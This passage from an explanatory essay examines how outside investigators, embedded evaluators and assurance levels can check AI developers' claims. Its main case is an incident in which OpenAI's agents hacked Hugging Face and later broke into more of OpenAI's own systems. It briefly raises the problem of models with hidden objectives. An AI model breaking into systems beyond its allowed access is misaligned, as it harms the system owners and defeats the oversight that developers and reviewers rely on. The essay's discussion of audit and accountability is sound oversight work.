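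Otherwise, the two reports are less independent than they look, because both relied on records that OpenAI held, and OpenAI said the investigators' work had informed its own analysis. The investigators also didn't endorse OpenAI's report. They hadn't seen it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The investigators' scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would be effective. METR had called for outside investigators to study causes and remedies after such incidents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The agents had also broken into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the last day the investigators could consider. The investigators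 thought it unlikely that agents had changed the stored messages in that period, but they had no transcripts to check this against.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers still learned much more than they would have from the company alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, and *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* adds that OpenAI's quoted essentially none of the models'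 reasoning.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can watch a model's training and ask about decisions as staff make them, instead of receiving a finished product or investigating after something goes wrong.

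Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

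METR is a more independent choice because it does not take payment for such work. By mid-October, six of its researchers had employee-level access at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that six people couldn't audit a frontier developer. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

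OpenAI's programme began with a dispute over why it had dismissed three employees in October. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak, and frightened employees will tell evaluators less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

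On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

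Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get selected resources instead of an employee's access. Even if Apollo's team started at once, its four months would end in mid-March 2027, so nobody can yet judge the arrangement by its published results.

A separate METR investigation at Anthropic suggests how hard publication may be. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had shown METR test scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help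 other developers speed up too.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions included some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers could follow most of the reasoning in the Hugging Face case, but here they have to take METR's word for an alarming conclusion. That is still better than having to take Anthropic's word, because METR has less to gain from the claim.

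### Levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" could mean anything from six days with supplied records to years of daily access. In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show these differences. They range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

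The Hugging Face examination would probably rank near the bottom of this scale, because it was short and OpenAI supplied all the internal data. A reader who knew its level would be less likely to mistake it for a full investigation. But a level describes how thoroughly auditors looked, not what they found, so a developer could truthfully advertise a high level after an audit that went badly.

### Whether to trust the reviewers

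Reviewers who depend on a developer's permission may soften their criticism to keep it. Wijk and colleagues admitted that such pressure had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. METR needs good relations with the companies, and the investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

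One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Giving them these powers would take a law, but until one exists, a reviewer can at least insist in advance on the right to list everything the developer refused to show.

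Confidentiality agreements are less of a problem when they cover facts but not opinions. Anthropic had the right to check METR's 2025 review for leaks, which METR understood did not include approving its conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's feedback led the investigators to edit the report's emphasis and tone. Readers can't tell whether those edits were all improvements. Publishing the developer's comments, with any dangerous details removed, would solve this.

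Some people also doubt reviewers who belong to the same social and professional networks as the developers. In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible commitments that it planned to make?*, a reader asked about METR's independence. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. The funder Open Philanthropy had apparently recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

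METR's unfavourable review of Anthropic's February report is good evidence that such ties don't stop METR from criticising the company. The ties may matter more when a developer claims to have found a danger. Reviewers who already worry about AI could also be too ready to confirm such a claim, even if they have no ties to the developer. A sceptic's confirmation would persuade more people, as with Kaminsky's critics in 2008, so a developer with real evidence should want at least one sceptic on the review team.

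There are also few outside reviewers to choose from. METR took part in most of the reviews described here and now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about both. Encouragingly, the six members of the DeepMind review found serious gaps in only about four months of combined working time. More people probably have the expertise to review an argument than to test a frontier model, and developers could share the reviewing among more of them.

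It is much easier for a reviewer to confirm through testing that a model finds serious flaws than to confirm that the same model is safe to use inside the company, because of the problem Seth and Sankarapu describe with hidden objectives. A careful reviewer of the safety claim should say that the team found no sign of danger, then describe how hard the team looked and what the search could have missed.

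### A model statement

Suppose a developer says its model has found 4,000 software flaws of high or critical severity and withholds the details. A reviewer could publish the following statement, and attackers would learn little from it beyond what the developer had already announced.

> We checked the developer's claim that its model has found 4,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. We did not consider whether the flaws were new or whether the developer should release the model. The developer chose us, paid a fixed fee before we began, and agreed in writing that we could publish our conclusions whatever they were. Three of us worked for five weeks with the full list of flaws, all the reports and the model. The developer refused to show us the results that the model had discarded, so we can't say how often the model raises false alarms. We picked 200 flaws from the list at random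 and tried to reproduce each one. We found that 170 (85%) were real, and we rated 110 (55%) high or critical. If the rest of the list is similar, the full list contains roughly 1,900 to 2,500 flaws of that severity. The developer rates another 24 flaws high, but we rate them lower because an attacker would need to be sitting at the computer. If the developer is right about all 24, the share rises to 67%. The developer removed the names of the affected programs and two paragraphs about how the model works, none of which affects our figures. It also asked us to call the claim "broadly confirmed", and we declined.
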